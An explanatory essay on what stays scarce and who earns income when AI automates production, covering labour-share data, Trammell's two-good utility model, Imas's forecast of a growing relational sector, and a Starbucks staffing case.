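# What stays scarce when AI automates most production: positional goods, human services and new kinds of consumption

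## What scarcity means when machines can make almost everything

Economists call a good scarce when people would want more of it than there is if it were free, so it carries a positive price. Concert seats are usually scarce in this sense, but air rarely is, even though it is useful. Machines have made many goods less scarce over the past two centuries, mostly by letting one worker produce what had once taken dozens. Artificial intelligence and robotics could lead to machines that need no workers, and economists have begun to ask what would still command a price in such an economy and who would collect the income. In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, argues that the analysis should start with what becomes scarce, because most of the rest follows from that.

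The question goes back at least to John Maynard Keynes, who predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) that the standard of living in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high a century later. He divided human needs into absolute and relative. People feel absolute needs, such as the need for food, whatever their neighbours have. They feel relative needs only if satisfying them lifts them above other people. Keynes thought that rich societies might soon meet the absolute needs and turn to other things, with perhaps a fifteen-hour week to share out the remaining work. He thought relative needs might be insatiable, "for the higher the general level, the higher still are they". He nonetheless concluded that humanity could solve its economic problem within a hundred years, barring major wars and rapid population growth, and said little more about relative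 needs.

### Four separate questions

A prediction that something "will stay scarce" can answer any of four questions, and people often run them together.

- Does the good keep a high price?
- Does it take a large share of all spending? This is its expenditure share: the price times the quantity sold, divided by everything people spend.
- Do wages rise, in the sense that an hour's pay buys more than it used to?
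- Does the labour share stay high? The labour share is the fraction of all income that people receive for work. The rest, the capital share, goes to the owners of machines, land and firms.

An old painting may sell for a fortune even though old paintings as a group account for almost none of a country's spending. A violinist's fee could rise every year while violinists' combined earnings shrink to nothing as a fraction of national income. Even the labour share can be misleading. Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch, points out in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that a few star entertainers could keep it high while typical wages fell relative to the economy.

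Workers have received roughly 60% of income over the long run, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Imas and Trammell together in 2026. The US share has been lower lately. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) charts a decline in the nonfarm business sector from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* records a further drop the next quarter. How much of the decline is real is debatable. Imas told Patel that accounting rules have changed a good deal over the decades and that, by one economist's estimate, the share has not fallen at all under constant rules.

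### When a good becomes 100 times cheaper

Suppose a household spends $100 a week, half on 50 machine-made goods at $1 each and half on everything else. If better machines cut the price of those goods to one cent, the share of the household's spending that goes to them depends on how many more it wants.

| Increase in units bought | Units per week | Spending on them | Expenditure share |
|---|---|---|---|
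| 20 times | 1,000 | $10 | falls to 10% |
| 100 times | 5,000 | $50 | holds at 50% |
| 180 times | 9,000 | $90 | rises to 90% |

The price drop is the same in every case, and the household always ends up with far more machine-made goods than before. Both extremes occur in real markets. Patients do not inject much more insulin when its price falls. But when coal became cheaper in nineteenth-century Britain, people found so many uses for it that total spending on it rose, which economists call the Jevons paradox. Patel notes that the paradox holds only for goods whose demand responds strongly to price, though people often invoke it as a general law of markets.

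The response depends on marginal utility, the benefit a buyer gets from one more unit. Marginal utility normally falls as quantity rises, so a second winter coat does less for its owner than the first. In a competitive market, relative prices follow marginal utilities, because buyers shift money towards the goods that give them more benefit per dollar until the benefit per dollar is equal across goods. Spending on a good therefore moves with its quantity multiplied by its marginal utility. Trammell's Forethought essay explains what this means for automation. If the quantity of a good doubles and everything else stays fixed, its share of spending stays the same if its marginal utility falls by exactly half, shrinks if it falls by more, and grows if it falls by less. Marginal utility drops fast near satiation, the point at which more of a good adds almost nothing to a buyer's wellbeing, so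 a good that people can have too much of will eventually take a smaller share of spending as it becomes abundant.

### What happened to farming

Food is the standard example. In 1900, 41% of American workers were in agriculture, along with nearly 22 million work animals, according to *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005). Tractors, better seeds and cheap fertiliser then greatly raised output on almost the same area of land. By 2000, only 1.9% of workers were in agriculture. Farming's share of GDP fell from 7.7% in 1930 to 0.7% in 2002.

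Household budgets show a similar pattern. Food took 42.5% of American household spending in 1901 and 13.1% in 2002–03, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Spending on food* (2006). That share has barely changed since, and was 12.9% in 2024, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Ag and Food Sectors and the Economy*.

This shift had two causes. The first was a price effect. Food became cheaper relative to other things, and since people can eat only so much, they bought somewhat more of it and spent the savings elsewhere. The second was an income effect. Households grew richer, partly because food was cheaper, and richer households want a different mix of goods even at unchanged prices. Economists call a good a luxury if it takes a larger share of the budget as the budget grows, so schooling and medical care can be luxuries in this sense. Food takes a smaller share. Imas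 cites an estimate by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that income effects explain over 75% of such shifts between sectors and price effects only about a quarter. If the same holds for AI, spending will depend more on what people come to want as they get richer than on which goods get cheap.

Farming also shows why some services became more expensive. As the output of each farm and factory worker multiplied, pay rose across the economy. Schools had to raise salaries too or lose their teachers, although each teacher still taught about as many children as before. A lesson therefore became more expensive relative to wheat. This is called the Baumol effect, after the economist William Baumol. Services whose productivity grows slowly rise in relative cost when productivity grows fast elsewhere. Spending and jobs can therefore concentrate in the parts of the economy where technology has improved least.

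Some of that happened inside the food business. Kassel (2023), in *Agriculture and its related industries provide 10.4 percent of U.S. employment*, counts 22.1 million jobs in agriculture, food and related industries in 2022, of which only 2.6 million were on farms. Most of the rest were in work such as processing, shopkeeping and serving meals. The analogy is limited, though, because the workers who left the land moved into jobs that machines could not yet do. If machines can do those jobs as well, we can still infer from the history of farming that spending will move away from whatever gets cheap and plentiful, but not that it will move towards work done by people.

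### Why wages can rise while the labour share falls

Even if robots outperformed people at every task, people could still be worth hiring, because of the economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Suppose a robot can make 100 chairs or teach 10 lessons in an hour, while a person can make one chair or teach one lesson. To teach a lesson, the robot gives up making 10 chairs, while the person gives up only one. If the robot's owner offers a person five chairs for a lesson, both gain. The owner gives up five chairs instead of 10, and the teacher gets five chairs for an hour's work instead of making one. Such trades are possible as long as robots are not better at everything in the same proportion and an hour of robot time has some other use.

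In the same example, the teacher can earn at most 10 chairs an hour, because at any higher price the owner would let the robot teach. If the number of robots then grows a thousandfold, that limit stays the same while chair output keeps climbing. The labour share therefore heads towards zero, although the wage has gone up. Trammell compares this to Italians, who earn more than they would if they were alone in the world, even though non-Italians collectively earn far more than they do.

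The average wage can rise even as labour's share of income falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) starts from the identity that the average wage equals output per worker times the labour share. With output of $100,000 per worker and a labour share of 60%, the average wage is $60,000. If output per worker quadruples and the share drops to 20%, the wage rises to $80,000. Autor and Kausik estimate that the falling labour share accounted for about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because the technology that lowered the share also raised output. They assume competitive markets, and would expect lower wages if the share fell because firms gained market power. In the baseline of a recent model of AI, *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), a 10% increase in the stock of AI raises output by about 1.4% and wages by about 0.35%, while labour's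 share of income drops by roughly 1%.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that computers can eventually do all valuable work and that computing power grows without limit. A worker's pay then settles at or below the value of the computing power needed to replace that worker, and nearly all income goes to the owners of computers. Total wages still end up at least as high as before. Restrepo argues that a group of workers could always separate from the rest of the economy and produce in the old way, so an efficient market cannot pay them less than they would make by doing so.

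That last step is weaker than it looks, because the walled-off workers would need land and energy, and if those are scarce they would have to outbid the machine economy for them. Restrepo accepts this but thinks the danger is modest, since advanced AI would also expand the supply of such inputs. The result also concerns only total wages, so particular workers can still lose heavily during the transition. Patel raises the more practical worry that fitting a person into a production line built for machines that think thousands of times faster may cost more than the person saves. Trammell himself takes no firm view on absolute wages and thinks they could fall to zero. Comparative advantage therefore gives a decent reason to expect that wages could survive automation, but no reason to expect that the labour share will.

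### What might stay scarce

The ceiling on the teacher's pay exists only because the pupil values a robot's lesson as much as a person's. But buyers may value some goods partly because a human provides them, so that a perfect machine copy is worth less to them. These are called human-intrinsic goods. A concert by human musicians is an example, and Imas would add much of teaching, care and hospitality. Such goods stay scarce however many machines there are, because people have limited hours to provide them. Restrepo doubts that they are an exception to his argument. He supposes that enough computing power could make up for any missing human touch, so the case for human services depends on buyers still preferring a person.

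Positional goods, a term from the economist Fred Hirsch, are goods whose value depends on how they compare with what other people have. If everyone's house gets bigger, nobody gains the pleasure of having the biggest one. These goods satisfy Keynes's second class of needs, and more production cannot supply them to everybody.

Fixed-supply goods stay scarce for physical or historical reasons. More machinery will not produce many more natural beaches or seventeenth-century paintings. Trammell's Forethought essay also includes natural resources and cleared flight paths for private jets in this group. Such goods need not be a large part of the economy. Mining, for example, is about 1.2% of US GDP.

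Contest goods, such as weapons, legal services, cybersecurity and advertising, are different because machines might make them in any quantity. People, firms and governments buy them to beat a rival. A country that doubles its arsenal gains little if its enemy does the same, yet neither can safely stop buying. Contest goods may therefore keep their share of spending long after a buyer without rivals would have had enough.

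The groups overlap. A house on the best beach is both in fixed supply and positional, and a private concert by a famous singer is both human-intrinsic and positional. But the groups differ greatly in who receives the money. The price of a human-intrinsic service goes at least partly to the person who performs it, whereas the rent on a beach goes to its owner and the price of a machine-built missile goes to the owners of the factory. So even if many things stay scarce, work could earn very little of total income. Imas accepts that land, energy and computing power may absorb a great deal of income.

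Imas expects labour to remain a substantial part of the economy, even if its share declines, because people in rich countries will spend enough of their growing incomes on goods and services that involve a human. Trammell expects this spending to grow more slowly than combined spending on fixed-supply goods, contest goods and new kinds of machine-made goods, so that the labour share eventually falls towards zero.

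## A two-good economy in which workers end up with most of the income

Trammell expects the labour share of income to fall towards zero, but his March 2026 Forethought essay begins with an economy in which it rises towards 100%. The economy has two goods, machine output and human labour, and people would much rather lose the human labour than the machine output. The example shows that even a weak preference for work done by people can keep the labour share high.

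### The utility function

A utility function gives a number to each combination of goods a person might consume, with higher numbers for combinations the person likes better. Trammell's function is

u(K, L) = 10(1 - e^-K) + (1 - e^-L)

K is machine output per person. L is the human labour that people buy for its own sake, such as a musician's performance. The constant e is about 2.718, and e^-K falls from 1 towards zero as K grows from zero. The machine term therefore rises from 0 towards a ceiling of 10, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The labour term rises in the same way towards a ceiling of 1.

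Nothing in the utility function favours labour. A person's utility can reach almost 10 with machine output and no human services, but it never exceeds 1 with human services and no machine output. The first small amount of machine output is worth ten times as much as the same amount of labour. The marginal utility of labour never exceeds 1, so people never badly need a little more of it. The function adds the two terms, so having more machine goods doesn't change how much people enjoy a concert.

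### From 9% to 99%

Suppose each person supplies one unit of labour, so L stays at 1, while machines multiply. The marginal utility of labour, e^-L, stays at 0.37, while the marginal utility of machine output, 10e^-K, falls as K rises. As before, we measure spending on each good as its quantity times its marginal utility. Workers receive all spending on labour and machine owners receive the rest, so labour's share of spending is also its share of income.

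| Machine output (K) | Its marginal utility | Spending on machine output | Spending on labour | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 2 | 1.35 | 2.71 | 0.37 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.0045 | 0.37 | 99% |

Workers do the same work in every row of the table, and people enjoy their services exactly as much, but the price of machine output falls relative to labour. A unit of labour buys a tenth of a unit of machine output when K is 1, about 5.5 units when K is 5, and about 810 units when K is 10. There are only 10 units per person when K is 10, so the figure of 810 mostly reflects how little anyone would miss one unit.

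When K is 10, machine output provides about 94% of total utility but brings in only about 1% of income. Tap water is similar. People would die without it, but they pay little for it because the last litre they use each day hardly matters to them.

The labour share first falls, from 29% when K is 0.1 to 9% when K is 1, because people are still short of machine goods and spend more on them as they become available. It then rises as K grows further. A falling labour share today is therefore compatible with the model, but it is not evidence for it.

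### Does each doubling matter as much as the last?

The share of spending that goes to machine output falls once doubling that output cuts its marginal utility by more than half. In Trammell's function, raising K from 1 to 2 cuts marginal utility by 63%, and raising K from 5 to 10 cuts it by more than 99%.

The dividing line is logarithmic utility. If people valued machine output at 10 ln K, its marginal utility would be 10/K, so doubling K would halve marginal utility and spending on machine output would be the same at any quantity. This means each doubling would add the same amount to wellbeing, so going from 500 to 1,000 units would be as good as going from one to two. Labour's share approaches 100% if the gain from each doubling dwindles to nothing, and zero if the gain keeps growing without limit.

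The table below replaces the machine term with other functions and leaves the labour term alone.

| Value of machine output | Labour share at K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 100 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10(1 - e^-K), Trammell's function | 9% | 99% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 10K/(1 + K), same ceiling but slower | 13% | 31% | 79% | 97% |
| 10 ln K, logarithmic | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 10√K, faster than logarithmic | 7% | 2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

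Trammell points out that his result holds for any utility function with diminishing marginal utility and an upper bound. If marginal utility only falls, each unit added in the most recent doubling of machine output was worth at least as much as the latest unit. Those units make up half the total, so spending on machine output can be at most twice what people gained from that doubling. Because utility has an upper bound, the gain from each further doubling shrinks toward zero, and so does spending on machine output.

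The ceiling determines where the labour share ends up, but not how much machine output it takes to get there. With the slower function in the table, which has the same ceiling of 10, it takes roughly a hundred times as much machine output to bring the labour share close to 100%. The 9%, 52% and 99% are therefore not a forecast. The units of K are also arbitrary, and nobody has measured where today's economy would sit on the scale.

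Trammell finds it hard to deny that the ceiling is real for any fixed list of ordinary consumer goods. Someone with warehouses full of luxury cars, clothes and fresh food, and robots that cook better than the best chefs, would prefer a single concert ticket to another doubling of all that, provided they like concerts even a little. He is less sure about other uses of wealth. For example, a philanthropist who wants to create as many happy minds as possible might value the billionth unit of machine output as much as the first.

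### Human services as a luxury

So far labour has gained because machines became abundant. Labour is also a luxury in this model, so its share of income can rise even if prices stay the same.

In Trammell's example, there are five units of machine output and one unit of labour for each person, and almost everyone has a budget of 1. Prices settle at about 0.1 for machine output and 0.5 for labour, at which the average person can buy exactly those amounts. One person with a different budget is too small a part of the market to affect these prices.

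If this person is poor, the first bit of money brings 100 units of utility per unit spent on machine output (10 divided by 0.1) and only 2 per unit spent on labour (1 divided by 0.5). Machine output is the better buy until the person has about four units of it, which cost 0.38 at unrounded prices. With a budget below 0.38, the person therefore spends nothing on labour.

Above that, the person buys both goods. To keep the benefit per unit of money equal between them, the person has to buy one extra unit of machine output with each extra unit of labour. Labour costs five times as much, so about five sixths of every further increase in the budget goes to labour.

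| Budget | Share of it that goes to labour |
|---|---|
| 0.38 or less | 0% |
| 1 (the average) | 52% |
| 2 | 68% |
| 10 | 81% |
| Very large | about five sixths |

In this economy, a technology that improves people and machines in the same proportion raises the labour share, as long as machine output starts out more plentiful than effective labour. If machine output doubles from 5 to 10 and effective labour doubles from 1 to 2, the labour share rises from 52% to 98%, even though the ratio of machine output to labour is unchanged.

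The person with a budget of 10 buys more than 15 times as much human labour as the average person. The function doesn't limit the hours anyone has to enjoy these services, and that omission matters a good deal for taxi rides and therapy.

### Why standard growth models give the opposite answer

Most economists who model full automation find that the labour share goes to zero. They usually start with a production function Y = F(K, L), in which the capital stock K and the workforce L together make a single good called output (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*).

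From this starting point, if capital and labour are hard to substitute for each other, continued improvements in machines push the labour share towards 100%, because labour becomes the bottleneck. The labour share falls to zero in these models only once they include some way for AI to take over what workers do.

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, treats AI as a rise in the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how strongly firms shift from one to the other when relative prices change. Once the elasticity is above one, capital's share of income rises toward 100% as capital accumulates. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, model an economy in which researchers automate old tasks and invent new ones for people. If capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, machines end up doing every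 task. Otherwise, automation and the invention of new tasks can keep pace indefinitely.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat tasks as weak links, so a shortage in any one of them holds back total output. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The fraction of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero, but workers keep about two thirds of income because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive. But if machines take over every task, output becomes proportional to capital and the labour share is zero.

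Three simplifications in the model keep a concert by human musicians from serving as a task that machines could never take over, even though it seems like one.

In models with only one kind of output, people either consume it or turn it into new capital. Labour can then stay essential only if it is essential to producing everything, including machines. That is hard to believe, since hardly anyone cares whether humans helped to make the machines. Trammell adds that if a shortage of labour did limit the production of machines, it would also slow the process by which machines become abundant and lose their share of income.

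In a model with a single output, the price of capital is constant because a new unit of capital always costs one unit of consumption. Economists adopted this assumption for simplicity and because the prices of capital goods and consumer goods moved together until recent decades. Since then, capital goods have become noticeably cheaper relative to consumer goods, and in the two-good economy that gap would become enormous.

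**Tastes that do not change with income.** A model can properly add many consumer goods into one quantity called "consumption" only if everyone has the same tastes and divides a budget in the same proportions whatever its size. Economists call such tastes homothetic. Homothetic tastes rule out luxuries by definition, so the models cannot predict that people will shift towards human services as they get richer.

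*Growth Automation and the Log Run Share* (2021) makes this last assumption explicit. It gives conditions that together guarantee a labour share of zero in the long run: robots can replicate themselves, enough patient households keep saving, and tastes become homothetic as incomes grow. It includes the condition on tastes to limit how far workers can escape automation by moving to other sectors.

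Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, raise a similar objection to Restrepo's model, in which nearly all income goes to the owners of computers. His production function turns work directly into consumer welfare, and doubling all the inputs always doubles the result. They think this may be too strong an assumption for production, since scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could still limit growth. Even if the assumption held for production, it could fail for consumption, because people demand relatively more health care, entertainment and education as they get richer. The model also leaves out satiation and positional goods. And they find it hard to imagine computing power replacing athletes, since human struggle is part of what makes sport worth watching.

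Still, workers are not guaranteed a large share of income just because machines cannot fully take over a task. Thompson and his co-authors give an example in which machines are only imperfect substitutes for people, but labour's share still goes to zero because output can grow without limit while the value of an extra unit of human work stays bounded. For workers to end up with most of the income, machine goods also have to lose their value quickly enough as they become more plentiful.

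Modeling buyers' tastes is also not enough if the model leaves out human services. Nordhaus considers consumers who choose between computer-made goods and everything else. In Trammell and Korinek's summary, if the two are poor substitutes, a shrinking share of capital goes into computer-made goods even as their quantity soars, much as in the two-good economy. But in Nordhaus's version capital also makes "everything else", so workers gain nothing from the shift.

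### When machines build machines

Trammell's alternative is to separate the production of machines from the production of what people consume. Machines build more machines without any human help, according to the equation

K(next period) - K(now) = sAK - δK

where s is the fraction of machines that work on building new ones, A is the number of machines each could build in a period if it did nothing else, and δ is the fraction that wear out. Suppose one machine in five builds machines, each of these produces one new machine a year, and one machine in ten wears out. The stock then grows by 10% a year and reaches ten times its original size after about 24 years.

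Labour does not appear in the equation, so a shortage of workers cannot slow this growth. But the remaining machines serve only consumers, who also want human services. If the machine output that reaches each consumer rises from 1 to 10 over those 24 years, the labour share rises from 9% to 99%, even though machine production is fully automated throughout. A model with one kind of output cannot produce both this growth in machines and this rise in the labour share, because labour in such a model is a bottleneck either for both machines and consumption or for neither.

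Faster progress in robotics would bring the high labour share sooner. Machines have long been improving much faster than workers. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that capital productivity in the US has grown at least 5 percentage points a year faster than labour productivity and general productivity combined, though they call their numbers very preliminary. Holding s constant is a simplification. People who already have nearly all the machine goods they want might not build many more machines, and the shift towards labour would then take longer.

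### How much would such tastes limit growth?

If human services become a bottleneck for consumption, they could also limit GDP growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculated how much in an earlier paper, *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They wanted to know whether a preference for human work could prevent growth of more than 30% a year, which they call explosive.

In their model, people consume many goods, at first in equal amounts. People value a fraction f of these goods only if a human does the work. Machines then supply unlimited amounts of the rest, and the displaced workers move into the human-only tasks. GDP remains finite because the goods are complements, meaning that more of one cannot fully make up for a lack of another. Its upper limit depends on f and on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily consumers swap one good for another.

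| Fraction of tasks only humans can do | Maximum rise in GDP, elasticity about 0.7 | Maximum rise in GDP, elasticity 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36,000 times | 89 times |
| 10% | 3,200 times | 32 times |
| 25% | 128 times | 8 times |

Erdil and Besiroglu consider 5–10% and an elasticity of 0.7 the realistic values, so they think GDP could grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold. Even in their pessimistic case, it could grow eightfold, which would count as explosive if it happened in less than a decade. They conclude that human preferences are very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They add that AI systems might come to own property and spend money, in which case human tastes would not set all prices. They also argue that energy use or military strength could grow explosively even if GDP did not.

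The answer ranges from 8 to 36,000 because it is sensitive to the two inputs, which are judgements rather than measurements. The fraction f also refers to today's tasks, which may be a poor guide to what people will want from each other when they are thousands of times richer. I put more weight on the general point that a modest preference for human work leaves room for a lot of growth.

The income from that growth need not go to the owners of machines. In the same model, the share of spending on human-only tasks approaches 100% as machine-made goods become unlimited, because consumers don't increase their purchases of those goods enough to offset the falling prices. An economy could therefore grow a thousandfold through automation while workers still receive most of the income, so Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate does not contradict Trammell's example.

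### One homogeneous machine good

Both calculations assume that machines only provide more of the same goods. In Trammell's function, going from K = 5 to K = 10 doubles the quantity of one homogeneous good, and Erdil and Besiroglu use a fixed list of goods. Marginal utility collapses in the two-good economy because people have nothing new to buy with the additional machine output. The ceiling of 10 applies only to the utility they can get from that one good. If machines also invent goods that no quantity of the old ones could replace, the ceiling can keep rising, and machine output may keep or even increase its share of spending however abundant it becomes.

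## Coffee shops and the forecast that human services will grow

Starbucks spent several years trying to sell more coffee with fewer workers, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic mugs and better seats had led more customers to stay, and that "small details and hospitality drive satisfaction". Imas opens his essay with this reversal because coffee shops look easy to automate. The drinks are standardised, and machines that could make them have existed for years. He argues that if automation were about to replace workers across the whole economy, it should have replaced those at Starbucks early.

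Starbucks turned only partly away from machines. In 2025 it extended a programme called Green Apron Service across its US shops, adding staff as well as software that decides the order in which baristas make drinks (MarketBeat, 2025). Cansler (2026) reports in *4 operations moves behind Starbucks' 2027 growth plan* that the company plans to test a new espresso machine and AI that helps baristas enter drive-through orders while they talk to customers.

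The first results were poor. In late 2025 Starbucks reported no growth in comparable US sales, which exclude new shops. Its operating margin fell by about five percentage points, partly because of the spending on labour and partly because of coffee prices and tariffs. A year later, comparable sales in North America were up 7.9% and the margin there had risen from 4.5% to 12.3%, according to Fast Casual's *Starbucks closes fiscal 2026 with 7.9% North America comp gain* (2026).

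It is hard to know how much of this recovery came from the baristas. The company attributed the larger average order to product mix, food, higher prices and delivery, and the better margin to lower restructuring costs and higher sales. MarketWatch's *A Starbucks turnaround is brewing* (2026) credits new drinks and refurbished shops. Starbucks also closed 250 North American shops in the quarter, which may have sent customers to the remaining ones. Roughly half of its customers use the drive-through, so they don't sit in the shop, and US delivery revenue has more than tripled in five years.

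Even if the extra baristas did raise sales, customers may have just liked getting their coffee sooner, since MarketBeat reports that service times improved. If so, a faster machine could have had the same effect. The Starbucks example supports Imas's forecast only to the extent that customers wanted a person to serve them, and sales figures can't show that.

### From cheaper goods to human services

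The forecast rests on Imas's argument about how people spend the extra money when they get richer. Suppose a household spends $600 a week on things that AI can make and $400 on other things. If AI halves the price of the first group, the same basket costs $700, and the household has $300 left over. Its real income has risen even though its pay hasn't changed.

Imas expects people to spend this money disproportionately on goods with a high income elasticity. Income elasticity is the percentage by which purchases of a good rise when a buyer's budget rises by 1%, and it is above one for luxuries. He thinks it will be especially high for human-intrinsic goods, which make up what he calls the relational sector. He includes nurses, teachers, therapists, childcare workers, clergy, tour guides, artists and craftspeople. As spending moves towards this sector, jobs follow, and the Baumol effect adds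 to the shift.

Imas draws on the philosopher René Girard to explain why people's appetite for relational goods would keep growing. Girard argued that people want things partly because other people want them. Such desires are comparative, so they are hard to satisfy permanently. Imas's own experiments on exclusive products and art prints support this part of the argument.

However, exclusivity and human contact are different things. A patient who wants a kind nurse doesn't need other patients to go without one, and a house on the best beach is exclusive even if robots built it. Girard's theory therefore gives a reason to expect more spending on positional goods, only some of which involve human work. Imas gave a simpler reason in an interview for *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He called art and performance "red herrings" and said that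 people value dealing with other people out of a basic desire to socialise. His explanation fits baristas and nurses better than Girard's does, but it is less clear that the desire for company has no limit.

### Separating income effects from price effects

Imas relies on Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021) for the claim that richer people want different things. *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* studies why economies move from farming to manufacturing and then to services. In many earlier models, income effects fade as countries grow rich. For example, people might need a minimum amount of food and divide the rest of their budget in fixed proportions. The 2021 model lets tastes keep shifting at any level of income.

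Their central equation compares spending in any two sectors. For a relational sector R and an automated sector A, it is

log(ωR/ωA) = (1 - σ) log(pR/pA) + (1 - σ)(εR - εA) log C + constant

Here ω is a sector's expenditure share, p is its price, C is real consumption, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between sectors. Each sector also has its own ε, which determines how demand for it responds to income. When σ is below one, a higher ε means a higher income elasticity.

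The first term on the right is the price effect. If σ is below one, people cut back only a little on a sector that becomes relatively expensive, so its share of spending rises. The second term is the income effect. Imas uses the same kind of preferences in a technical note to his essay. There, he lets productivity grow at different speeds across sectors and adds a role for comparative desires.

Using American household data, Comin and colleagues estimate income elasticities of 0.37 for agricultural goods, 0.83 for manufactured goods and 1.20 for services. A household whose budget grows by 10% therefore buys about 12% more services but about 4% more agricultural goods. The underlying parameters are similar for households above and below the median income. They are also similar in India, where food and other agricultural goods make up about half of household spending.

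To explain the past, they used data from 39 countries since the Second World War. They put the recorded incomes and prices into the equation and calculated how much of the predicted shift in employment within countries each effect would produce on its own.

| | Agriculture relative to manufacturing | Services relative to manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Income effect alone | 98% | 84% |
| Price effect alone | 2% | 27% |

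The figures for services add up to more than 100% because incomes and relative prices moved together. Attributing all of the overlap to prices leaves 73% for income.

Imas's figure of "over 75%" comes from an earlier version of the paper, which Comin and colleagues revised in July 2019. They attributed "over 73%" of the change to income effects in their June 2020 draft, and only "the bulk" of it in the abstract of the published version. The difference is small, but the percentage covers only the shifts that the model predicts, and the model accounts for just 57% of the variation in service employment relative to manufacturing. The economist Timo Boppart used a different model of tastes and found that income and prices contributed about equally in the United States.

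The relative importance of income and price effects could also change with AI. In the American household estimates, doubling real consumption raises spending on services relative to manufactured goods by about 40%, while doubling the relative price of services raises it by about 67%. Income effects dominated in the past because incomes changed much more than relative prices did. If AI made manufactured goods a hundred times cheaper, the price effect could easily be larger.

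Both effects would still favour human services, as long as σ is below one. But the estimates of σ describe substitution between broad sectors, and food is a poor substitute for a haircut. A machine therapist could be a much closer substitute for a human one. If σ between them were 2, doubling the human's relative price would halve spending on the human relative to the machine, so the Baumol effect would work against human therapists.

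The services in these data also include much more than Imas's relational sector. Comin and his co-authors divided the economy into nine sectors and found the highest income elasticity in finance, insurance and real estate, not in community, social and personal services. In the American household data, demand for housing rises with income at least as fast as demand for other services, but much of the spending on housing goes to the owners of buildings and land.

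Finally, the model assumes that workers in each sector receive a fixed fraction of what the sector produces, so spending that moves into services always brings jobs with it. This assumption is reasonable for studying the twentieth century, but it rules out machines taking over the services too.

### What richer households buy

Imas finds the same pattern in household budgets today. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2022 spending survey, the highest-income fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the lowest-income fifth. The ratio was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education, so these took up a bigger share of rich households' budgets. The economist Joachim Hubmer also finds that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services.

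These categories are only rough measures of demand for human services. A restaurant bill covers ingredients and rent, and the survey's entertainment category includes televisions and pet food. College tuition pays for a credential as well as for teachers' attention. Imas also points out that billionaires, who could buy any machine-made entertainment they like, spend much of their time on podcasts, at live performances and on social media. But the time they spend on an activity doesn't show how much paid work it creates, and an evening spent talking with strangers on social media creates very little.

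Trammell raised a more basic objection in a comment on Imas's essay. A comparison of rich and poor households in the same year shows how people spend extra money when the same goods are on sale to everyone, but economic growth also brings new goods. Trammell's example is someone in medieval England with 40 times the average income. We could learn very little from that person's budget about how much an American with $40,000 spends on human services today. Similarly, the middle class of the future could be richer than today's billionaires and still spend a smaller share on other people, because it will have things to buy that don't exist yet.

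Imas replied that the medieval rich had no highly automated substitute for a craftsman, while today's rich do and still tend to choose people. He also expects many new goods to be relational. His reply makes today's budgets a better guide than medieval ones, at least for the near future. But it doesn't establish how people will choose once machines offer far more than they do now, and Trammell notes that the model in the technical note leaves out new kinds of goods.

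### Who would pay for the services?

Even if the labour share falls, Imas expects labour to remain "a substantial share of the overall economy". He puts no number on "substantial", which makes the forecast hard to test.

Workers in the relational sector also receive only part of what people spend on it. The price of a latte covers beans, rent and profits as well as the barista's wages. If the sector took 40% of all spending and paid half of that in wages, its workers would receive 20% of total income.

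A common objection is that people who lose their jobs to AI won't have the money to buy human services. In an earlier essay, Imas described how an economy could shrink if owners of capital already had all they wanted while displaced workers could afford nothing. He now argues that this is less likely, because comparative desires are so hard to satisfy that the owners will keep finding relational goods to buy.

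That explains why the owners would keep spending, but not how much of the money would reach everyone else. The model of Comin and his co-authors can't show this either, because every household in it works and owns the same amount. It therefore includes no displaced workers without savings.

Patel described the problem as a leak. People who sell services to each other will also want machine-made goods, so money will keep flowing out of the human economy, while machine production doesn't require baristas.

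A simple calculation shows what this implies. Suppose one group owns all the machines and everyone else lives by selling human services. The workers spend a fraction m of their income on machine-made goods, and the owners spend a fraction s of theirs on human services. Investment in new machines counts as spending on machine-made goods. For the workers' income to hold steady, the money they send to the owners must equal the money that comes back:

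m × workers' income = s × owners' income

The labour share is then s/(s + m).

| Owners' spending on human services (s) | Labour share if workers spend 20% on machine-made goods | Labour share if workers spend 50% on them |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 4% |
| 10% | 33% | 17% |
| 30% | 60% | 38% |

Human services don't disappear in any of these cases, because the workers can always cut each other's hair and teach each other's children. But the workers' share of income is small if the owners have little interest in human services, and smaller still if the workers are so poor that they spend most of their pay on machine-made necessities. Imas would expect s to rise as the owners get richer. The owners' limited time to enjoy being served would restrain that rise, although they could pay more for each hour or hire several people at once.

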